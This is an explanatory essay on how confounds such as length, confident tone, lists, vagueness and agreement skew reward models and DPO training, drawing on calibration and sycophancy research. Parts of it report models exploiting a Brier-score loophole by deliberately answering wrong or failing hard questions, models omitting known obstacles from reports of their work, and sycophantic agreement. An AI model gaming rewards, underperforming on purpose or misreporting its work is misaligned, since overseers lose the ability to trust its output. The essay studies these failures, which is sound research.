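The numerator shows two ways a confound can gain weight. The first is mean bias, a nonzero $\mu_s$, which means that chosen responses have more or less of the confound on average than rejected ones. The second is correlation leakage, a nonzero $\Sigma_{cs}$, which means that differences in the confound are correlated with differences in the intended property. Moya and colleagues prove that if either is present, the confound's weight is nonzero in all but exceptional cases.

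### An example with honesty and length

Suppose one response in every pair is more honest and one is longer, with each difference scored as +1 or −1. The table describes five datasets of 1,000 pairs each, grouped by the traits of the chosen response. In every dataset, the chosen response is more honest 60% of the time, so $\mu_c = 0.2$. The last two columns give the solution for $\beta = 1$.

| Dataset | More honest, longer | More honest, shorter | Less honest, longer | Less honest, shorter | Honesty weight | Length weight |
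|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither route | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Mean bias only | 350 | 250 | 250 | 150 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Leakage only | 425 | 175 | 75 | 325 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| Both, cancelling | 450 | 150 | 100 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Both, favouring length | 500 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

In the first dataset, length has no effect on which response wins and gets no weight. This stays true if the length differences are +3 and −3 instead of +1 and −1, even though length then varies far more than honesty. Length differences that are positive as often as negative, and unrelated to honesty, can't bring the margins closer to 2. So in this linear model, a confound doesn't get weight just because it varies a lot.

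On the leakage-only dataset, the model learns to penalise length even though the longer response wins exactly half the time. The more honest response wins 57% of the time when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter, so the labels do favour short responses. This preference doesn't show up in the overall average because the more honest response is usually the longer one.

In the cancelling dataset, the longer response wins 55% of the time, but only because it is usually more honest. The more honest response wins 60% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, so the model gives length no weight. In the last dataset, the more honest response wins 67% of the time when it is longer and 40% when it is shorter. Honesty still predicts 60% of the labels on its own, but the model gives most of the weight to length.

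A confound with no spread at all can get even more of the weight. If every chosen response and no rejected one opens with "I'm not certain, but", the phrase gets a weight of 2 and honesty gets none, because the phrase alone brings every margin to exactly 2.

The approximation replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, which introduces an error below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2. The margins in the table stay below 1, and the exact DPO loss gives similar weights (0.14 and 0.55 in the last dataset). But when a feature predicts every label, its weight keeps growing under the exact loss. In one experiment with larger margins, Moya and colleagues found that the linear formula underestimated the spurious weight, and that correcting for the curve's flattening fixed this. The other main assumption, that the features are fixed, is harder to correct for because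 a language model's internal features can change as it trains.

### When the range of a confound matters

The cancelling dataset is an exception to the theorem, but datasets like it arise whenever annotators judge by the intended property alone and the model can measure that property perfectly. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a similar result for ordinary linear regression. If the labels depend only on the core feature, the fitted model on average doesn't rely on a correlated spurious one. In practice, at least three things can prevent this cancellation, and the range of the confound matters in two of them.

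The first is stopping training early. In the cancelling dataset, the first training step gives length half as much weight as honesty. If training follows the linearised gradient, length's weight peaks at about 0.08, when honesty's is 0.25, and then falls back to zero. On the kernel account, this happens because the pattern "more honest and longer" has three times the eigenvalue of "more honest but shorter", so the model first learns what the two features share and only later separates them. Moya and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation in which annotators judged by the causal features alone. The spurious weight overshot its predicted value and then slowly fell, but was still too high after 15,000 steps.

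A feature with larger values affects the margin sooner. Tripling the length differences in the last dataset in the table cuts length's final weight to a third, so its final contribution to the margin stays the same. After the first step, however, its contribution is nine times as large as before, or 13.5 times honesty's instead of 1.5 times. A developer who stops training early would therefore get a model that relies more on length.

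Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that developers use to prevent overfitting, also affects which feature a model learns. A feature with a wide range needs only a small weight, so the penalty affects it less. Bombari and Mondelli show that a common form of this penalty makes a linear model rely on the spurious feature even if the labels depend only on the core one. The penalty strength that gives the best results on new data from the same source lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases this reliance, so a developer who tunes the penalty on such data won't notice the problem. DPO's $\beta$ doesn't have this effect in the linear model, because it scales all the weights equally.

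The third is that the model may not be able to detect the intended property reliably. If the model can identify the more honest response in only 80% of pairs in the cancelling dataset, and its errors are random, honesty's weight falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and length's rises from zero to 0.14. Annotators still ignore length, but it now provides information about honesty that the model can't detect directly. This problem is serious for honesty, which depends on what a model believes, and much less serious for formatting.

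All three can occur in a neural network, as can the preference for available features that Hermann and colleagues found. A network can also learn a confound that has no mean bias overall but predicts the label within each kind of prompt. So a confound with a wide range can still be a problem for a neural network, even though the linear model gives it no weight for its spread alone.

### Why more data from the same source doesn't help

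The solution depends on the averages $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which are properties of the source. Collecting more pairs only estimates them more precisely. Moya and colleagues divide the model's shortfall in use into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a shift error, which doesn't. The shift error arises when the confound is related to quality differently in use than it was in training. To a first approximation, the resulting change in the average log-likelihood is

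$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s\,(\mu_s^{\text{use}} - \mu_s^{\text{train}}),$$

if the causal averages stay the same. Without a shift, relying on the confound does no harm, which is why a test set from the same source won't reveal it.

A model trained on the last dataset in the table always picks the longer response, because length has more weight than honesty. It is right in 65% of pairs from that source. If the longer response is better in only 35% of the pairs the model is used on, it will be right 35% of the time. Training on a million more pairs from the original source wouldn't change this.

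Moya and colleagues increased a small neural network's training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs and tested it on pairs in which the spurious correlations were reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25%. In this setup, the causal features were noisy measurements of quality, while one spurious feature tracked quality almost exactly, so the training data favored relying on the spurious feature. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a similar limit for reward models in robotics. Standard methods improved only slightly as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000, which the paper attributes to a growing reliance on spurious features.

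To reduce the shift error, a developer has to change $\mu$ or $\Sigma$, which requires a different kind of pair. Counterexample pairs can reduce the mean bias, and ties add variation in the confound without favouring either direction. Length has a weight of 0.40 in the mean-bias dataset. That weight would fall to 0.04 if the average squared length difference were nine times as large and the average difference stayed the same.

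## Calibrated uncertainty and the preference for a confident tone

When developers try to teach calibrated uncertainty, the obvious confound is a confident tone. Annotators can notice tone in a single response, but calibration shows only over many. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It claims 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 24 are right. The second group is calibrated, because 24 out of 40 is 60%. The first is overconfident, because only 75% of its answers are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap by its share of the answers:

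$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\big| = 0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09.$$

A model that gives Ngerulmud as the capital of Palau with 80% confidence is correct, but 80% could still be too high or too low for questions of that kind. Ten answers are too few to tell, because a model that is right 60% of the time will get at least eight out of ten right in 17% of such tests. With 100 answers, its chance of getting at least 80 right is below one in 10,000. Annotators compare only two responses at a time, so they can easily reward a tone without being able to check whether the model's accuracy justifies it.

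### The first measurements

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested an early open reward model on questions about capital cities. The responses were just phrases such as "I think it's", so the scores reflected wording, not accuracy. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with a strengthener such as "I'm certain" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements means the plain version would beat the hedged one 99.7% of the time.

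The labels used to train this reward model show a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, so hedging alone predicts only 50.3% of the labels. Annotators also didn't favour strengtheners, which appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. If that means a split of 45.5% to 54.5%, the labels justify a score difference of about 0.2, far less than 5.89.

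Zhou and colleagues attribute the reward model's penalty for hedging to a human bias against uncertainty, but their comparison of chosen and rejected texts doesn't control for accuracy. When they prompted nine language models to express their confidence, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty 53%. Annotators may therefore have rejected some hedged answers because they were wrong.

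Preferring plain statements still amounts to preferring a confident tone. In a user study, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed added certainty. When the response was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

Later that year, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, varied only the stated confidence of each answer. They took responses from RewardBench, a set of preference pairs for testing reward models, and appended a random confidence score to each, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3. All the reward models they tested favoured the high-confidence version, whether the answer was originally chosen or rejected. The bias was weaker without a prompt explaining the confidence scale. It also appeared in the implicit rewards of models trained with DPO.

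### Newer reward models and judges

The bias has persisted in much stronger reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested five on multiple-choice questions, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. But hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average.

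| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | The same loss after correction (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer, maths questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (used by Zhou and colleagues) | 9.4 | −3.6 | 26.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 1.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 3.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 5.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 0.7% |

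The oldest model lost the least accuracy, though it started with less. In one exception to the general pattern, the AllenAI model scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain one 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers.

The correction in the table works on the reward model's internal representations. Fein and colleagues averaged these over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference as a "hedging direction", and removed that direction before the model computed its score. On a broad knowledge test, the uncorrected Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version on 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.6% of those it got wrong. After the correction, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The reward model evidently had some information about which questions it could answer, but the penalty on hedging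 had kept that information from showing in its scores.

Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. When Fein and colleagues removed one for labels of "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, the correlation between correctness and the label that Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, although a weaker correction did no harm.

Judge models have a similar bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), judges used a reference answer to mark each answer correct or incorrect. Adding hedges to GPT-4's correct answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 92.7% to 73.7%, and Llama-3-8B's from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo was an exception, with accuracy rising from 86.5% to 88.5%. The accuracy of human judges with the same reference answers barely changed, from 87.3% without hedges to 87.0% with them.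 That test used only 100 answers, but it suggests that people penalise hedges much less when they can check the facts.

Scorers like these can give a correctly labelled pair a negative margin because the preferred response hedges. A filter that keeps only large margins would therefore discard many of the pairs that teach a model when to be unsure.

### Does a biased scorer make a model overconfident?

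Comparisons of models before and after preference training suggest that the training makes them express more confidence. Zhou and colleagues found that base models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used more hedges than strengtheners, while the versions trained on human feedback used more strengtheners than hedges. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and found that the ratings were spread out before preference training but clustered near the top afterwards.

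In *Reward Bias Substitution*, however, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, a reward model that penalises hedges heavily, and found that the trained model's stated confidence did not change. When they added a penalty on length, its responses became shorter, but it also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. They argue that suppressing one confound can push training towards another that is correlated with it. The starting model had already gone through preference training, so it may have had few hedges left to remove.

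Overconfidence also has causes unrelated to tone. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that the later stages of ordinary training and fine-tuning added little accuracy but considerably increased calibration error, both in image classification and on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to benchmarks that give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy. A model's overconfidence is therefore weak evidence that its preference data had a tone confound.

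Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to isolate one possible cause, sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The experiment compared three versions of Qwen3-8B. One had no further training, and another was fine-tuned on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. The third went through 750 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging. The model could also earn up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty, so the experiment didn't test sycophancy alone.

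On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the untouched model, 0.099 for the trivia model and 0.103 for the sycophantic one. Neither difference from the sycophantic model was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41). After Sahoo fitted a correction to each model's probabilities on separate questions, the errors fell to 0.060, 0.037 and 0.042 respectively. These results don't show a collapse in calibration. Sahoo emphasises that the corrected sycophantic model was still worse than the trivia model, but it was also better than the untouched one.

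The training may have been too weak, as Sahoo suggests. In a check before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted answer in two out of three sampled prompts. The test also measured the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D, and a model can learn to sound more certain without changing those probabilities.

### Rewarding stated confidence when it is accurate

If developers know the right answers, they can reward calibration directly. They ask the model for an answer and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, then give it a reward $f(c)$ if the answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. When the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

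$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c).$$

A proper scoring rule is a reward whose expected value is highest when the model's stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that its answer is right. Some sensible-looking rewards are not proper, such as one that gives $c$ for a right answer and $1-c$ for a wrong one. Its expected value is $(1-p) + (2p-1)c$, which is linear in $c$. If $p$ is 0.6, the model receives 0.52 on average by stating 60% and 0.60 by stating 100%, so this reward trains the model to be overconfident.

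The Brier score fixes this by squaring the error. It gives $-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, so

$$E(c,p) = -p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = -(c-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on $c$, and it is highest when $c = p$. With $p = 0.6$, stating 60% earns −0.24, stating 90% earns −0.33 and stating 100% earns −0.40.

More generally, take any positive function $w(c)$ and choose rewards whose slopes are $f'(c) = (1-c)\,w(c)$ and $g'(c) = -c\,w(c)$. Then

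$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial c} = w(c)\,\big[p(1-c) - (1-p)c\big] = w(c)\,(p-c).$$

The expected reward rises until $c$ reaches $p$, then falls. The Brier score has $w = 2$ everywhere. The log score, which gives $\ln c$ or $\ln(1-c)$, has $w = 1/(c(1-c))$.

These rules assume that $p$ is fixed, but a model can change $p$ by choosing a different answer. Under the Brier score, its highest expected score is $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. The model can therefore earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

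*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares such rewards on maths problems and on reading questions with two source passages removed at random. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) after training with five of these rewards.

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Easy maths | Easy reading | Hard reading |
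|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $0$ | 95.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | 95.3% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | 95.3% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| $1+\ln c$ | $\ln(1-c)$ | 93.9% | 20.2% | 2.0% |

With the plain Brier score, the model stopped answering correctly. Adding 1 for a right answer solves the problem, because the best expected reward becomes $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which always increases with $p$. Doubling the Brier part changes the best expected reward to $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward by deliberately failing the questions it finds hard. Under this reward, accuracy on the hard reading questions fell by more than half, but it stayed near 32% on the hard problems in the same maths dataset. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when models exploit such a loophole.

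The choice of $w$ also matters because training rarely reaches the optimum. If $w$ is larger near $c = 1$, claiming too much draws a larger penalty than claiming too little by the same amount, so the trained model should lean towards underconfidence. Tan and colleagues saw this pattern in nearly all their tests. Models they rewarded only for correctness, with no penalty for misplaced confidence, were the most overconfident.

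A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration on every kind of question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examines a model trained with RLCR, which combines the Brier score with a reward for correctness. The model was underconfident on an easy maths test, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.5%, and overconfident on a harder one, with an ECE of 23.1%. Fine-tuning on confidence statements beforehand roughly halved both errors.

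### Without an answer key

All these rewards require someone to mark each answer right or wrong, which is feasible for maths and trivia but not for many questions people ask chatbots, such as whether to change careers. Tan and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't cover partial credit and that marking errors can distort the confidence a model learns.

Marking answers with a judge model can bring back the tone confound. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of its answers when they sound sure but only 60% when they are hedged. With the reward in the third row of the table, a hedged answer with a stated confidence of 60% earns $0.6^2 = 0.36$ on average, while an unhedged answer with a stated confidence of 80% earns $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The model therefore learns to sound sure and to predict the judge's verdict instead of the truth. GPT-4o's 19-point drop on hedged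 answers was about as large as the 20-point gap in this example, even though GPT-4o had the reference answers.

Leng and colleagues propose two methods that need no answer key. The first uses preference labels instead, fine-tuning the reward model to score a chosen response higher when it states high confidence and a rejected response higher when it states low confidence. But a chosen response is only better than its rival, and both may be wrong. For this fine-tuning, they also kept only pairs with clearly different scores, so the reward model's existing biases could influence which pairs it learned from.

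The second method scores the response without its confidence statement and compares the result with a running average. Higher stated confidence earns more reward when the score is above average and less when it is below. The adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $c$, so its optimum is always 0% or 100%, and it isn't a proper scoring rule.

Both methods reduced calibration error in most tests. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, a Llama model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.173 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.046 with the second method. But its AUROC, here the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one, stayed at 0.58. On a science test, ECE fell from 0.068 to 0.032 and AUROC from 0.65 to 0.59. On both tests, the model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but was no better at separating right answers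 from wrong ones.

### Hedging everywhere

A model can also learn the opposite confound and hedge every answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that swapping labels in preference data might reduce overconfidence, but warn that it could introduce new biases. If the labels always favor hedged responses, training gives the model no incentive to learn when hedging is appropriate.

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure whether a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Its ECE is zero whether it states 60% every time or states 90% and 30% as appropriate. The Brier score, negated so that higher is better, averages −0.24 for the constant answer and −0.15 for the informative one. A proper scoring rule therefore rewards a model for distinguishing the two kinds of question, which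 neither ECE nor a general preference for hedging does.

Models seem to have some of the information they need to judge whether their answers are correct. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that a base model gave high confidence to most of its answers, right or wrong. After calibration training, it gave much lower confidence to the wrong ones. The paper argues that the model's internal states already contained a weak signal of correctness, and that the training made the model express it.

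The placement of hedges also matters to users. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew the answers added hedges to all of an AI partner's wrong messages and none of its correct ones. People's acceptance of the errors fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct messages did not change significantly. When the AI's own uncertainty determined which messages were hedged, 29 wrong messages and 13 correct ones received hedges. Acceptance fell by about 16 points for the hedged errors and 18 points for correct messages, but neither change was statistically significant.

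## Honesty and the pull of length, agreement and vagueness

A developer can check calibration with an answer key and enough questions. Checking honesty takes more, because an honest response and a dishonest one can be identical. Suppose two models both answer that a bridge opened in 1932. The first believes it, while the second believes the bridge opened in 1936 but has learned to give the date users expect. Only the first is honest, but a rater can't tell the two apart by reading their answers.

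A reward model is in the same position, since its score depends only on the prompt $x$ and the response $y$. Let $h$ be 1 if the response matches what its writer believed and 0 if it doesn't. The most a reward model can learn about honesty is

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid x, y],$$

the share of cases in which a writer who gave this response to this prompt believed it. To estimate that share, it has to use whatever in the text tends to accompany honest answers, and a surface feature may serve as well as anything else.

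Preference pairs add another difficulty, because the honesty label depends on what the model that wrote the response believed, but training changes a different model. For example, "I don't know the title" is honest from a small model that doesn't know it. If a developer uses that response to train a larger model that does know the title, the larger model learns to hide what it knows, even though the label is correct.

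### Comparing statements with beliefs

The MASK benchmark avoids the problem by asking for the model's belief separately. Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the speaker believes it is false and intends the listener to accept it. A language model converts both the belief and the statement made under pressure into values for the same proposition.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of this pressure. Some prompts give the model a reason to misreport a well-known fact or to invent statistics. Others test whether it will stick to a falsehood it has already told, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation on request. In the sixth, the system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to misstate them, so there is no need to ask what the model believes. The draft and disinformation prompts are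 the most debatable as tests of honesty, because a model that writes what a user requested may be complying more than trying to deceive that user.

Developers could label preference pairs in the same way, by first asking the model being trained a neutral question and then choosing the response that matches its answer. Those labels would be valid only for that model, and only while its beliefs stayed the same.

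Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs catches false assertions but not omissions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that the models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

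The word "known" means that the models had the information and left it out. Under the stricter account by Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, honest speech must be as informative as the exchange requires, so the omission is dishonest even if every sentence is true. A rater who sees only the final message can't notice an obstacle that it doesn't mention, and may well prefer that message to one that admits the work is incomplete. It is unknown whether such ratings caused the omissions, because OpenAI compared finished models rather than different training data.

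### Five exaggerated features

Scorers can't observe honesty. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features that scorers might respond to instead: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used the double rewrite devised by Reber and colleagues, in which a language model wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. For example, one original answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and thereby lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague version says that it helps with weight and improves well-being. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

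The scorers were four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data and three commercial judge models. They preferred the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases, including 89.5% for lists and 60.1% for length. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

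The models' strong preferences sometimes matched people's. The reward models disagreed with people about lists only about 15% of the time, because people also chose the lists. People picked sycophantic answers about 50% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often, but the judge models picked them 75% to 85% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then correlated the difference in each feature with the choice between the two responses. The mean correlation was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices. Careless voting can't explain this gap, because random errors would pull the human correlation towards zero without making it negative.

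The two correlations can't show where the reward models' preferences come from, because both were measured on the rewritten pairs, and the people who judged those pairs didn't label the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response used a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. The labels therefore already favoured lists and jargon. Vagueness had about the same correlation with the training labels as with the new votes, yet the reward models chose vague answers much more often than people did. That preference probably arose during training, perhaps because vague answers shared some other feature that the labels favoured.

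The paper concludes that reward models amplify small imbalances in their data. This may be true, but its main measure counts only which response scored higher, not by how much. Suppose a reward model learned from the labels that jargon wins exactly 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it would score the response with jargon 0.18 points higher. If the responses in each pair differed only in jargon, the one with jargon would always score higher, so the measure would show a 100% preference for jargon even though the reward model had not amplified the imbalance. Filtering by margin depends on the size of the lead, so a feature that adds 0.18 points will seldom decide which pairs a filter keeps, while one that adds two points often will.

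To reduce these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. They fine-tuned the reward models on these counterexamples, mixed with ordinary pairs from the voting site Chatbot Arena. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

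Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain the two increases as overcorrection, since the reward models had chosen lists no more often than people did, and sycophantic answers less often. This is likely because the answer with the feature loses in every pair, so the reward model learns that lists are bad, when it should learn that they don't matter. With vagueness, the same design could harm honesty. A model that lacks the details should give a less specific answer, but if vague answers always lose, it will get more reward for inventing them.

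### A few hundred pairs with lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took pairs from UltraFeedback whose ratings differed by more than one point and deleted every pair in which a response contained a list or bold text. They then added a small number of biased pairs, in which the two responses were identical except that the chosen one had the formatting. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in formatting. An unbiased reward model should choose the formatted response about 50% of the time.

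| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Prefers the list | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% at most about 500.

The linear model of preference training explains why so few are enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of biased pairs, and score the difference in lists as 1 in those pairs and 0 in all the others. The average difference $\mu_s$ is then $\varepsilon$, and so is the average squared difference $\Sigma_{ss}$. Lists are unrelated to quality here, because the two responses in a biased pair have the same content. With $\beta = 1$, the final weight on lists is

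$$\tilde\theta_s = 2\,\frac{\mu_s}{\Sigma_{ss}} = 2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} = 2,$$

whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. The share of biased pairs affects only how quickly the weight gets there, which would explain why the preference rises with the share in a single pass through the data.

The weight is so high because the dataset has no other pairs with lists to lower it. If lists had also appeared in 30% of the ordinary pairs, on the chosen side half the time and with no relation to quality, then 0.7% of biased pairs would give a weight of only about 0.05. Trying to delete every pair with a list therefore makes a reward model more vulnerable to the few that remain.

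A reward model trained without any deletions was also biased, preferring lists 92.5% of the time and bold text 89.0% of the time. Yet in a standard set of pairs from UltraFeedback, bold text appears in 3.15% of chosen responses and 2.62% of rejected ones, so its presence predicts only 50.3% of the labels. Zephyr, trained with DPO on that set, preferred bold text 37.5% of the time. The two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but one difference is that the reward model was trained only on pairs with large rating gaps.

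Deleting the formatted pairs also removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. The two scores are trained to predict the labels together, with a penalty when the quality score rises with the number of lists or bold words. This reduced the preference for lists to 53.0% and for bold text to 50.5%, and accuracy on the harder chat questions was 72.8%.

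Bias in a reward model carries over to the language models trained with it. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from a Llama 3 model, paired the best with the worst according to a reward model, and trained the language model on the pairs with DPO. It used more lists and bold text after training with any of the four reward models they tried, including the one trained on data without formatted pairs. The effect was stronger when the language model generated new responses during training and the reward model scored them. After 20,000 pairs, a model trained this way was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 pairs from a fixed dataset, and its bias continued to grow.

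### Agreement with the user

Agreement is a harder confound to handle than formatting, because it is good only when the user is right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but the human raters also favored truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

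That analysis didn't separate warranted agreement from flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two in three sets of human preferences. A language model judged whether each user claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

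| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Agreement alone predicts 55.3% of the labels in hh-rlhf, 54.3% in Chatbot Arena and 50.7% in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Much of this small advantage over chance comes from cases where the user was right. The exception is invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena (+23.4), where agreement predicts nearly 62% of the labels but is usually the wrong response. That figure may come from few pairs, because the study required only more than 100 per cell. If this cell has close to the minimum, sampling error alone could easily shift the result by seven points.

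*ELEPHANT* (2025) also reports mixed results for 1,404 requests for personal advice. Preferred responses contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones, but did not differ on two other measures of sycophancy, including whether the response accepted the user's framing.

It is only partly reassuring that annotators mostly reward agreement when it is deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset with many valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. Suppose every pair has one response that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, the labels are always right, and 80% of users' claims are valid. Agreement then predicts 80% of the labels. A model that can tell valid claims from invalid ones with 75% reliability does better by always agreeing, because a claim that looks invalid to it has only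 a 43% chance of being invalid. The model has to be more than 80% reliable before disagreeing with such claims improves its accuracy. Correct labels can therefore produce a model that always agrees, if most users in the data are right and the model isn't good enough at spotting the ones who are wrong.

The instructions given to a judge model can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, then used the resulting scores to train a small Llama model with reinforcement learning. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had chosen the values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. When values were chosen at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

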